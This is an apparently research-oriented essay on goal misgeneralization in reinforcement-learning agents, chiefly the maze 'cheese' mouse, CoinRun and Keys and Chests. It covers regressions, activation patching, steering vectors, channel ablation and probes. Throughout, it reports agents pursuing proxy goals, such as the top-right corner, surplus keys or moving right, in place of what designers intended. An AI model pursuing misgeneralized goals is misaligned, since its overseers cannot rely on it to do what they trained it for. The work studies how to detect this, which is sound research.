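The severity of a visual problem can change which kind of failure an agent appears to have. Langosco and colleagues used altered contrast to illustrate capability failure, and a CoinRun agent that cannot make out platforms or enemies will fail at whatever it is trying to do. In a maze, a milder change in contrast might leave large, dark walls recognizable but hide a small piece of cheese. The mouse would then walk competently to the corner, which would look like goal misgeneralization.

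Restoring the contrast in the same levels tests whether low contrast caused the failure. If the mouse now reaches the cheese, low contrast was the cause, and the mouse had both the skill and the inclination to reach it. If it still goes to the corner, low contrast was not the only obstacle. Misperception remains possible, because the network could misidentify the cheese or fail to detect it in that place even at normal contrast.

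### A mistaken goal or a different one

Suppose an agent trained to reach a yellow line goes to whatever is bright in the red channel. In a test, it walks past a green line to a red gem. One could equally say that the agent is looking for the line and has mistaken the gem for it, or that its goal has become red brightness and the gem meets that goal.

The case for misperception rests on how the agent was trained. Reward always came from the line, and the network learned to use red brightness only as a way to find it. Similarly, a person who mistakes a stranger for a friend and waves has not acquired a desire to greet strangers. On this view, a faulty detector explains the behaviour and the goal needs no correction. Langosco and colleagues lean towards this view when they write that their agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position.

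The opposing answer starts from the fact that the person has a standard by which the greeting was a mistake. He knows his friend in other ways, and will be embarrassed when the stranger turns round. The maze agent is not known to have any such standard. If the network contains no other representation of the line, its response to the gem is wrong only relative to the designer's intention. The post *More examples of goal misgeneralization* gives as the core feature of such cases a goal that was correlated with the intended one in training but differs from it in some test situations, as red brightness does.

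Langosco and colleagues classify their test with the gem and the line in this second way. They call it observation ambiguity, a variety of goal misgeneralization in which several visible features identify the goal in training but later stop occurring together. They say the case counts only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines and not gems. The training reward left this open, since every rewarded object was both yellow and a line.

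Their general distinction also leaves the question open. They write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward. An agent needs to recognize objects in an image both to predict what will happen and to determine whether a situation earns reward. Supervised learning has the same ambiguity. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention an image classifier that confuses wolves with huskies because of snow in the background. Most people would call this a mistake of perception, but some researchers also interpret it as goal misgeneralization.

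A model that Brown and Young fitted to their agents shows how little the choice of description may affect the predictions. They represent an object as a list of features φ, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for the others. A matrix *M* records how similar the network's training treats any two features as being. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal object *g*, the model gives another object the value

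*V*(φ) = *V*(φ<sub>g</sub>) × (φ · *M*φ<sub>g</sub>) / (φ<sub>g</sub> · *M*φ<sub>g</sub>).

If the goal is a red cross and *M* gives shape a weight of 3 and colour a weight of 1, for example, a blue cross has three quarters of the goal's value and a red ring has one quarter. If *M* also contains a similarity of 0.5 between red and blue, a blue ring has one eighth of the goal's value, although it shares no feature with the goal. Brown and Young call this effect feature confusion. In the model it is part of what the agent values, although the name sounds like misperception. Either reading gives the same probability that the agent will choose the blue ring.

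An agent's behavior can help distinguish misperception from a different goal if the agent has another way to check what it has found. If an agent with memory touches the gem, receives no reward and leaves to look for the line, it is reasonable to conclude that it mistook the gem for the line. An agent that keeps returning to the gem looks more like one with a different goal, though it may simply be unable to learn from the experience. This test does not apply to the memoryless maze networks, because they cannot remember that the gem gave no reward.

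For a memoryless network, an experimenter could instead retrain only the early layers, which process the image, to name objects, and leave the layers that choose actions unchanged. If the agent then went to lines, repairing its perception would have been enough to change its behaviour. This would favour the first answer, but only if the early layers are the ones that recognize objects and the later layers can still use their output correctly after the change.

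Shah and colleagues test for capability by training the agent further, which puts the boundary between capability failures and goal misgeneralization in a different place. If shrinking the image has removed the object, no amount of training will enable a memoryless agent to detect it, so its failure is one of capability. If the object is plainly visible in a channel that the agent ignores, a few examples may be enough to teach the agent to use that channel. The earlier failure then counts as goal misgeneralization, even if training only had to change how the agent recognized what it was looking for.

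## Positive evidence for competing goals

Ruling out poor navigation, chance and misperception would not prove that an agent has two goals, because there may be explanations nobody has thought of. The case is stronger if the hypothesis of conflicting goals also predicts the agent's behavior correctly. A mouse with two goals should choose between them based on features of the maze that matter to those goals, such as the distance to each. It should take a direct route to whichever it chooses. If an experimenter makes one goal more or less attractive and changes nothing else, the choice should shift accordingly.

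Most of the published evidence on the maze agent concerns how its choices depend on the maze. There is less evidence that it takes direct routes. In an earlier post, Mini and colleagues published maps of the network's action probabilities that show it competently pursuing both the cheese and the path to the top-right corner. But they chose the mazes to show this, and they warn that the selection gives a somewhat slanted view.

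### Predicting the outcome from the maze

After watching videos of the agent, Grietzer and Turner suspected that it went for the cheese more often when the cheese was close to the mouse or to the top-right corner. To test this, they used the 5,239 of 10,000 runs that came from mazes with a usable decision square. For each maze, they calculated ten distances between landmarks, some in a straight line and some in steps along the passages, and one measure of the cheese's position in the image.

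They then used logistic regression, which fits a formula of the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *p* is the probability that the mouse gets the cheese and each *x* is a feature of the maze. They fitted the coefficients on 80 per cent of the mazes and predicted the outcomes in the other 20 per cent. Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4 per cent of the time. A formula with three distances is right 82.4 per cent of the time:

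| Distance | Accuracy using it alone | Coefficient among the three | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse gets the cheese less often as any of these distances grows. The fitted constant, *b*<sub>0</sub>, is 1.355. These numbers make sense only if the distances are standardized, with zero as the average and one unit as a standard deviation. If the units were squares, the formula would predict that the mouse misses most cheese one square from the fork and one from the corner.

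On that reading, the mouse gets the cheese about 80 per cent of the time in an average maze, but only 49 per cent of the time if the cheese is one standard deviation further from the corner. Grietzer and Turner rely on the signs of the coefficients, not their sizes, which they consider unreliable.

### Which distances matter

The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are hard to separate because their correlation is 0.886. A standard measure of this problem is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. Here the factor is about 4.65, which makes a coefficient's standard error about 2.2 times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated. Grietzer and Turner treat any factor above 4 as a warning. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of only 1.05.

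When two features overlap this much, either can replace the other. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about 37 of the 5,239 mazes. In a second sample of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not lower accuracy.

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three-distance formula to 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for step distance and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance from the fork was zero in three networks and positive in one.

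The influence of straight-line distance from the fork is therefore doubtful. This matters because it was the only behavioural effect that Turner had proposed, on theoretical grounds, to look for before the project began. The paper and the post print its coefficient in a larger regression with opposite signs, +0.523 and −0.523. The plus is probably a misprint, since the paper says the sign never changed.

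### Predictable choices and random ones

Mini and colleagues reason that if features of the maze predict which goal the network pursues, the goal is "context-dependent, rather than chosen at random". The regression rules out a mouse that chooses at random with the same odds in every maze. No feature of the maze could predict that mouse's choices, so the best possible accuracy would be 71.4 per cent. The regression did 11 points better, which is about eight times the sampling error for a single validation set of some 1,050 mazes.

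But a choice can depend on the maze and still be largely random. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.824 in 83 per cent of mazes and with probability 0.176 in the rest. It gets the cheese in 71.4 per cent of runs overall, and an observer who knew the exact probability in every maze could predict only 82.4 per cent of the outcomes correctly. Both figures match the real agent, yet 71 per cent of the variance in this mouse's results comes from chance within mazes. The regression's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the agent's mixed behaviour is random.

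Random errors that add up along a route would also make the outcome predictable, and Grietzer and Turner acknowledge in a footnote that such errors could explain why step distance affects how often the mouse gets the cheese. Random errors explain the strongest predictor, the cheese's distance from the corner, less well. The regression already includes the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, so a mouse that only makes random errors has no obvious reason to do worse when the cheese is farther from the corner. However, the regression leaves out the number of forks on the route, so some of the effect of a difficult route could show up in the other distances.

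Poor detection explains the strongest predictor much better. If the network detects cheese best where cheese appeared in training, it should reach the cheese less often as the cheese moves away from the top-right corner. Plots that the team posted in reply to a question about their first analysis show this pattern. The mouse always got the cheese when it was inside the five-by-five training region and did so less often when it was further out, though the decline was not linear.

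A later post, *Exploring shard like behavior*, found that cheese in a maze without walls changed the same agent's action probabilities mainly on squares near the cheese. This also fits the explanation that the agent detects cheese less well at a distance. However, a simple classifier could predict whether the maze contained cheese from the activity in nearly every layer of the network, wherever the mouse was. Distant cheese therefore affects the network's activity, although the layers that determine actions may not use that information.

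The network trained with the largest region offers another way to test this explanation. During training, its cheese could appear anywhere in a region of 15 by 15 squares, which covers many mazes entirely, yet Turner found a few videos in which the network did not go to the cheese. If poor detection in untrained places were the only cause, nearly all of its misses should involve cheese outside that region. Neither the post nor the paper reports where the cheese was when the network missed it.

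### Changing one distance at a time

Hand-edited mazes avoid some of these problems because the experimenter can change one distance and hold the others fixed. When Grietzer and Turner lengthened only the passage to the cheese, a first move towards it became less likely. Accumulated errors cannot explain this change, and neither can detection that fades with distance in the image, because that distance stayed the same.

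It remains possible that the policy has difficulty tracing the longer route. The evidence is also informal, since Grietzer and Turner describe their experience with such edits as extensive but not rigorous and give no figures. Mini and colleagues illustrate the effect with one pair of mazes, in which the longer route makes the policy far less likely to pursue the cheese. Edits that change only the straight-line distance from the fork are harder to make and gave mixed results.

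Another pair of mazes, from the team's first post, shows the effect of the corner. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour to fetch cheese close to the top right. In the other, the cheese is further from the corner, and the mouse won't make a two-square detour for it. This second piece of cheese is closer to the mouse both in steps and in a straight line, so route length and distance in the image can't explain the refusal, but poor detection of cheese outside the training region can.

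A single fault would therefore be unlikely to produce both results, but two faults could, for example if the mouse traced long passages badly and also detected cheese badly away from the corner. To tell two faults from two goals, an experimenter could change how attractive or accessible the corner is instead of changing the cheese, because that should not affect either fault.

There is a little evidence of this kind. For an experiment on the network's internal activity, Mini and colleagues edited mazes to open a path to the extreme top right. They report that the policy was more strongly attracted to the corner when such a path existed. A policy with competing goals would behave this way, but so would one that simply tends to follow passages leading up and to the right, because the edit adds such a passage.

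### One utility function with discounting

Even if the cheese and the corner both attract the mouse, the conflict could take several forms. In the simplest, the mouse assigns a fixed value *C* to the cheese and a fixed value *K* to the corner, and discounts each by a factor γ for every step it has to walk. With *a* steps from the decision square to the cheese and *b* steps to the corner, it chooses the cheese if γ<sup>*a*</sup>*C* > γ<sup>*b*</sup>*K*, which means

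*a* − *b* < ln(*C*/*K*) / ln(1/γ).

Such a mouse has a single consistent objective, although an observer would see it go sometimes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. With the discount factor used in training, 0.999, the mouse will walk up to about 20 steps further for the cheese if it is worth 2 per cent more than the corner, and up to about 95 steps further if it is worth 10 per cent more. For distance to explain its varying choices, the mouse would therefore have to value the two almost equally or discount more steeply than its training did.

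This model predicts that the mouse will get the cheese more often when the corner is further from the fork. Grietzer and Turner found some support for this but set it aside as a statistical artifact. When they added the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square to their three distances, accuracy rose from 82.4 to 84.1 per cent, and the new distance had a positive coefficient of 1.099. The same distance had a negative coefficient on its own, and they could not think of an intuitive mechanism for the reversal.

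The geometry of the maze suggests one. Because there are no loops, the path from the cheese to the corner must pass through the decision square:

steps(cheese, corner) = steps(fork, cheese) + steps(fork, corner).

The regression already included the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, so the length of the path between cheese and corner added only the number of steps from the fork to the corner. The positive coefficient means that the mouse gets the cheese more often when the corner is farther from the fork, other things being equal. A long path between cheese and corner often just means that the cheese is far from the fork, which would explain why the coefficient is negative when path length is used on its own.

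In the first post, the straight-line distance from the fork to the corner also had a positive coefficient (1.326). A commenter suggested this was simply because a distant corner is less attractive.

This is better evidence of competition than the effect of distant cheese, since a mouse that fails to detect or reach the cheese is less likely to be affected by the length of the other branch. It isn't conclusive, because the regression predicts how whole runs end, and a mouse that enters a long corner branch by mistake has more chances to turn back. An experimenter could check by lengthening only the corner branch and measuring the probability of the first move.

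Straight-line distance is a more serious problem for the simple model. Discounting depends on the number of steps, so the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner should not itself affect the mouse's choice. But its coefficient stayed strongly negative, at −2.181, after Grietzer and Turner added the number of steps from the cheese to the corner as a variable. The mouse that makes the longer detour but refuses the shorter one is also hard to reconcile with fixed values.

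Grietzer and Turner suggest a more complicated utility function that might work. The mouse would receive value on every turn, with more value closer to the top right, and a fixed bonus for touching the cheese. It would discount later value and would not know that the cheese ends the run. A detour near the corner would then lose the mouse little value, because it would keep receiving high value along the way, while a detour elsewhere would delay its arrival at the higher-value squares. They doubt that such a model would predict the agent's behaviour well, but they did not test it.

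### Several drives that depend on the situation

They prefer an explanation based on shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner first proposed for human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that rewarding events form and particular contexts activate. For example, if someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the thoughts that led them to meet the friend become stronger and later influence them in similar situations.

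In the maze, one shard would steer the mouse towards the cheese and another towards the top right, and each would have more influence in situations like those in which training rewarded it. During training, when the mouse moved clearly towards the cheese rather than the corner, the cheese was almost always nearby and in the top-right region. This would explain why the mouse is later more likely to go to cheese that is close to both the fork and the corner.

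But a network's *skills* may also work best in situations like those it trained in. Worse detection or route-finding could therefore cause much the same decline as a weakening cheese shard.

The theory is also imprecise about what competition means inside a network. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) asks why behaviour should split into distinct shards, and what it would mean for them to compete or form coalitions. Its best guess is that the theory makes empirical claims about the representations that large reinforcement-learning models form in training. Without such claims, talk of "shards" may only restate that the mouse's behaviour depends on the maze.

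One way to distinguish shards from a fixed utility function is to see whether the mouse keeps to its plan. If a discounting mouse with fixed values chooses the cheese at the fork, then after one step down that branch the cheese is a step closer and the corner a step further away, so the mouse has even more reason to continue. Shards could make it turn back, because its new position might activate them differently. Grietzer and Turner weakly suspect that the agent is inconsistent in this way. Statistics from the decision square cannot show whether it is, but maps of action probabilities on every square could help.

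A reversal would still not prove that the mouse has shards. A fixed utility function that depends on the mouse's position, or a network that misjudges the route from some squares, might also produce one. The experimenter would have to check that the mouse can follow the passage from the square where it turns back.

A commenter on the post argued that the agent might be too weak to show much about how more capable agents decide. He predicted that as agents improve, a model of them as cheese-finders would become simpler and more accurate than shard theory. He also expected that a more advanced algorithm, DreamerV3, would produce an agent that gets the cheese in over 90 per cent of the test mazes.

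Turner replied that the network was strong enough for its task, since it got the cheese in nearly every training run, as did a network with a quarter of the channels in each layer. He would have been somewhat surprised by a result above 90 per cent. They discussed a bet, but the thread contains no result. A high score would show that another training method avoids the mixed behaviour, but it would not explain what causes that behaviour in the original network.

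### Goals richer than cheese and corner

"Cheese" and "corner" may be poor descriptions of what the mouse pursues. Mini and colleagues initially described the agent as having these two goals. Because they expected to find both, they dismissed mazes that did not fit as exceptions. They corrected themselves in the same post, concluding that the agent's goals were not just some combination of getting the cheese and going to the top-right region, although they still thought it had some kind of top-right goal.

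In some of the exceptions, the mouse stops short of the corner. In one example from the paper, it settles towards the bottom right. If its goal were specifically to reach the top-right square, it should go all the way whenever a path is open. A broader goal, such as moving up and right through the passages, might fit better, but it would have to predict where the mouse stops in new mazes. Otherwise an observer could explain every odd run by adding another goal.

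The experiments in *Exploring shard like behavior* also cast doubt on a simple corner goal. In a 15 by 15 maze with no walls or cheese, the agent clearly preferred the top right only near the edges and other corners. In the middle, its moves had no consistent direction. When the experimenter put cheese in the top-right corner, the agent headed there from a larger part of the maze. Its attraction to the corner may depend on passages or edges that guide it. But a maze without walls is very unlike anything the agent met in training, which limits these conclusions, as acknowledged in the post.

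Langosco and colleagues show how changing a single feature can improve the description of a goal. Their CoinRun agent might have been trying to reach the wall at the end of the level, or just to move right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

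### Surplus keys and unopened chests

A competing goal can be collecting objects as well as reaching a place. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Keys and Chests, a maze environment where only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. The researchers describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

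In training, every key was useful because there were always more chests to open. Keys were also a more frequent sign of progress than rewards, so the agent could easily learn to pursue them. In a test maze with three chests and six keys, the last three keys are useless, but collecting them reduces the agent's discounted reward only slightly. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a 60-step detour lowers the value of a chest opened afterwards by only about 6 per cent.

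This looks like a conflict between a goal of collecting keys and a goal of opening chests, but the agent could also be following a fixed routine of fetching a key if one is in sight and otherwise going to a chest. If the two goals compete, the agent should sometimes choose a chest one step away over a key 30 steps away. If it is following the routine, it should go to any key in sight, however far away. Langosco and colleagues report no test of this kind.

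The number of opened chests doesn't help much either. A chest opens whenever a mouse with a key comes across it, so some may open by accident while the mouse is on its way to another key. An experimenter would need to look at whether the mouse opens chests that require a detour.

The top-right corner of the screen shows the keys that the mouse has already collected. The agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach these pictures, apparently mistaking them for keys it could still collect, and left one or more chests unopened. This loses the agent much more reward than gathering surplus keys does, because it gets no reward for a chest it leaves closed.

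If that interpretation is right, the agent's behaviour involves both a misplaced goal and a perceptual error. It approaches the pictures because it is attracted to keys, and it never gives up because it cannot distinguish the pictures from real keys. An experimenter could test whether the pictures or the top-right corner attract the agent by moving the display to another corner and seeing if the agent follows. If it does, redrawing the stored keys so that they no longer look like keys should stop the chase. If the agent still collected keys it could not use, the perceptual error would explain the chase but not the surplus keys.

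## Evidence from inside the network

When a mouse walks past the cheese, its route alone doesn't show whether the network detected the cheese, but the network's intermediate calculations can help. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Most layers of the maze network are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter's activations form a grid, called a channel, in which each position corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. If a filter responds to cheese, its channel shows roughly where the cheese is.

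### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels while moving the cheese around, and found eleven that visibly track it. In channel 55, for example, the activations are positive wherever the cheese is and negative in most other places.

This is evidence against the simplest form of blindness, in which the network doesn't represent cheese at all outside the region where it appeared in training. It also fits how convolution works, because a filter that learned to detect cheese in the top right should also detect it in the lower left. But the last layers have separate weights for each position, so they may have learned to act on a cheese signal from the top right without learning to act on the same signal from elsewhere. The network's middle layers could then represent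 distant cheese without this affecting its choice of move.

The researchers picked the eleven channels by eye. They did not compare how strongly the channels respond in mazes where the mouse takes the cheese and where it walks past it, which would be the most direct test of misperception.

### Replacing the activations

A channel may track the cheese without affecting the mouse's moves. To test whether the eleven channels affect them, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, recorded these channels, and used the recorded values to replace those in the original maze, leaving the rest of the calculation to run as normal. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, however different the walls are, and values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse behave as if the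 cheese were there.

Across 200 mazes, replacing the values in these channels with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11 per cent. The cheese location encoded in these channels therefore influences the choice at the decision square. Since the action sometimes changed even when the cheese location matched, the channels probably also carry other information, or the replacement itself disturbs the network.

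A second measurement gave a weaker result. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the location of the cheese changed. But about 70 per cent of their effect remained when the location stayed the same, and Turner had expected a clearer difference. The average may hide important changes, since most squares in a maze are passages where the mouse has little to decide.

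Neither measurement rules out a mouse that detects cheese only in some places. If such a mouse misses cheese in the lower right, inserting values from a maze with cheese near the top right would supply the missing signal, and the mouse would change course. The researchers also illustrated the reverse replacement, which is more informative. When they inserted values from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right, much as it does when real cheese is far away. An experimenter could test whether the signal for distant cheese affects the mouse at all by inserting values from a maze without cheese instead and checking whether the action probabilities differ.

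### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues also added a cheese signal to the network by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value they had tuned on one maze, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited activation, even when this meant ignoring the real cheese.

The edit worked reliably when the target was in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. One team member guessed that in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time, but had not measured this.

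Faint detection in the first half of the network can't fully explain these failures. The signal in channel 55 might be fainter when real cheese is far from the training region, but the edited signal has the same strength everywhere, and the mouse still tends to ignore it in distant places. Something in the second half must also favour targets near the usual route. It could be a competing pull towards the corner, difficulty in tracing unfamiliar routes, or final layers that never learned to respond to signals from distant positions.

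The researchers removed the cheese from 100 mazes and targeted each free square in turn. They scored each attempt by the normalized path probability, which measures how reliably the mouse takes each step of the direct route. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with a weaker edit to all eleven channels. Over a 20-step route, that difference would make the direct path about four times as likely. Real cheese drew the mouse more reliably than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it.

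The edited network's scores fell as the target moved away from the path to the top right, but so did the unedited network's. Mini and colleagues therefore took the ratio of the two, using a subset of seven channels. On average, the edit made the mouse more likely to reach the target at every distance from that path. This suggests the signal has some influence even in places where it seldom determines where the mouse goes, which favours a conflict or a routing problem over final layers that don't use the signal at all.

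### Perception or motivation

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues tried to remove the influence of the cheese. They measured the activations halfway through the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set from the first. They called the difference the cheese vector and subtracted it from those activations at every step of a run.

When the mouse is on the starting square, subtracting the vector restores the activations of a maze without cheese. It may not do so elsewhere, because the researchers calculated the vector with the mouse on that square and the activations change as it moves. Even so, the subtraction made moves towards the cheese much less likely at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Random numbers of similar size made its behaviour incoherent instead, so disturbing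 the activations does not by itself explain the effect.

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese in one part of the image. This would explain why a vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, but usually failed otherwise. It would also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the network already detected the cheese. If the vector represented how strongly the mouse wanted cheese, adding it should make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly.

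The failed addition is also evidence about why the mouse walks past the cheese in some mazes. If the cheese signal was too weak, amplifying it should have helped. The test is imperfect, because doubling a nearly absent signal leaves it nearly absent, and the final layers may not use it anyway.

If subtracting the vector only hid the cheese, the mouse should behave exactly as it does in the same maze with the cheese removed. It did in two of the mazes that Mini and colleagues illustrate, but in a third the two policies differed. The researchers conclude that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but "not the whole story".

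Readers of Mini and colleagues' original post disputed whether these experiments had affected the mouse's motivation. One asked why the researchers treated channel 55 as part of a "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might just encode where the cheese is. A person who is told that the cake has moved to another room will go there, but she doesn't like cake any more or less than before. The researchers answered that a motivation in a network must eventually be made up of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant any part of the calculation that draws the mouse to a place and tracks the cheese when cheese is present. They added that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

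On that definition, editing the perceived location of the cheese does change the motivation, but misperception becomes harder to separate from goal conflict because both would count as a weakening of the same cheese-seeking circuit. A similar difficulty arises with a Minecraft agent that attacks a villager standing under leaves. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) attributes the attack to the agent mistaking the villager for a tree, but still classifies it as goal misgeneralization.

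Another reader, who was fairly sure that the mouse simply stops seeing the cheese, proposed a test. Subtracting the cheese vector from the input image removes the cheese from the picture. The subtraction should have much the same effect in the next few layers, which mostly decode the image. At the layer where it stops having this effect, the network has presumably begun to plan its moves. A similar layer-by-layer comparison could help explain why a mouse ignores distant cheese. If the difference that the cheese makes is strong in the early layers and gone by the last ones, the network detected the cheese but lost or overrode the information before choosing a move.

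### A vector for the corner

Evidence that the network represents the cheese doesn't show that it also has the goal of reaching the corner. That would require a counterpart to the cheese-tracking channels for the corner, and Mini and colleagues found only a partial one. They edited a maze to open a path to the extreme top right, then subtracted the network's activations in the original maze from those in the edited one. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" to the network's activations made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. In one maze where the mouse normally settled towards the bottom right, it went all the way to the top right. The vector often worked in other mazes too.

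These results suggest that the network represents how high a priority the corner is, and that the vector raises that priority. But the edit also adds a passage, so the vector may only trigger a habit of following passages up and to the right. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner, so whatever normally draws it there does not depend on this vector alone.

When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, both effects appeared. The network can therefore respond separately to changes in the cheese and corner signals. This would be expected if two goals contribute to the choice, but it could also happen if the network has separate signals for the cheese and for open passages.

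### A channel that signals "up"

The last convolutional layer is much closer to the mouse's choice. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley (2023) built two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the mouse must go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. He then looked for activations that differed strongly between the two. In channel 121, activations summed to about 36 when the path to the cheese led up and to less than 11 when it led in any other direction.

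Betley next collected mazes of 25 by 25 squares in which the mouse stood on the decision square and the channel's total was above 30. There were 1,000 with cheese in the training region and 1,000 with cheese elsewhere. In each of these mazes, moving up led either to the cheese or to the corner:

| Cheese location | Up leads to | Likeliest move is up | Likeliest move is not up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training region | cheese | 99.5% | 0% |
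| Training region | corner | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Elsewhere | cheese | 34.7% | 4.4% |
| Elsewhere | corner | 60.4% | 0.5% |

When the cheese was in the training region, a high total almost always meant that the cheese was up. When the cheese was elsewhere, it was up in only 39 per cent of the cases with a high total, but the mouse still went up in 95 per cent of them. Channel 73 behaved almost identically for moves to the right. Betley warns that the contrast is probably exaggerated, because decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region.

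To test whether channel 121 influences the mouse, he set it to zero and ran the mouse in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up. He used mazes of 15 by 15 squares because the mouse hardly ever reached cheese in that corner of the largest ones. Setting the channel to zero raised the success rate from 40 to 52 per cent, with a standard error of 1.3 points on the increase. The mouse reached cheese it had previously missed in 15.7 per cent of the mazes and missed cheese it had previously reached in 3.5 per cent.

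One reading is that the mouse has a single goal, reaching the cheese, and a defect in its navigation. On this reading, channel 121 is supposed to indicate the way to the cheese. It did so reliably in training, so the final layers learned to follow it. In unfamiliar mazes it often points to the corner instead, and the final layers follow it there.

Betley hypothesizes that many components of the network each push for a move towards either the cheese or the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. As a "wild guess", he proposes that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then to the cheese, and that training ended before the older goal had disappeared. A commenter pointed out that this is essentially what shard theory describes, and Betley agreed.

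It is also possible that channel 121 encodes a decision that earlier layers have already computed. It sits just before the final layers, and a high total is associated with moving up, whether the cheese or the corner is in that direction. In the training region the mouse almost always chooses the cheese, so a channel that encoded only "go up" would appear to track the direction of the cheese. Its apparent errors elsewhere would then result from the mouse's choice of the corner rather than explain it.

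Under all three accounts, setting the channel to zero should help when the cheese is in the bottom right, because any edit that makes the mouse less inclined to go up should help there. Betley chose those mazes for that reason. Removing the cheese might be more revealing. Without cheese in the maze, a damaged compass for cheese should give no consistent direction, whereas a channel that carries a pull towards the corner should still point along the route to it. But even if the channel does point that way, the compass account could still be right if the network treats the corner as the place where unseen cheese is likely to be.

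The experiment does give some evidence about navigation, because zeroing a channel adds no skill. In many of the mazes that the mouse newly solved, it probably already had the ability to reach the bottom right, though some gains may have come from wandering along the bottom of the maze for longer. The mouse still missed the cheese in 48 per cent of the mazes, so one channel accounts for only part of the problem. Betley found that even zeroing 16 important channels in one maze left the mouse heading for the cheese, because the information is spread over many channels.

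### Two proxies in one agent

Different parts of a network can also track different things without visible conflict. The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues trained has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. During training, the actor becomes more likely to repeat moves that turn out better than the critic estimated. During testing, the critic does not influence the moves.

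In the test with a permeable end wall, the agent passed through the wall all 114 times, but the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of it. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic to value being at the wall.

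The agent showed no mixed behaviour at the wall, so this disagreement between its parts is not a goal conflict in the sense that applies to the mouse. It does show how internal evidence can mislead. An experimenter who took the critic's estimate as a record of the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stay at the wall, and been wrong every time. The critic's lower estimates beyond the wall may also be unreliable, because the agent never went there in training and its critic was therefore not trained on such images.

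*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied when a CoinRun agent should ask a supervisor for help. With methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made a mistake. Further investigation suggested that, in contrast to the cheese-tracking channels, this internal state did not represent the coin at all. An agent like that has no conflict between the coin and the right-hand end, because the coin cannot influence it. Hilton and colleagues did find a feature that responds to coins in their CoinRun agent, so this isn't true of every agent trained on the game.

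### Reading beliefs and plans with probes

Inspecting channels by eye works for the location of a piece of cheese on a grid, but less well for information spread over many activations. Researchers now commonly use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a linear probe can predict the goal's location, the information is present in a form that later layers could easily use.

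Recent studies of language models that act in small grid worlds use probes to separate what an agent believes from what it does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trains separate probes for the agent's position, whether it holds a key, and the state of a door. Together they estimate the situation the agent believes it is in, so its actions can be judged against that situation instead of the real one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also recovers the location of the goal and the agent's next several planned moves. It argues for examining the agent's internals partly because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

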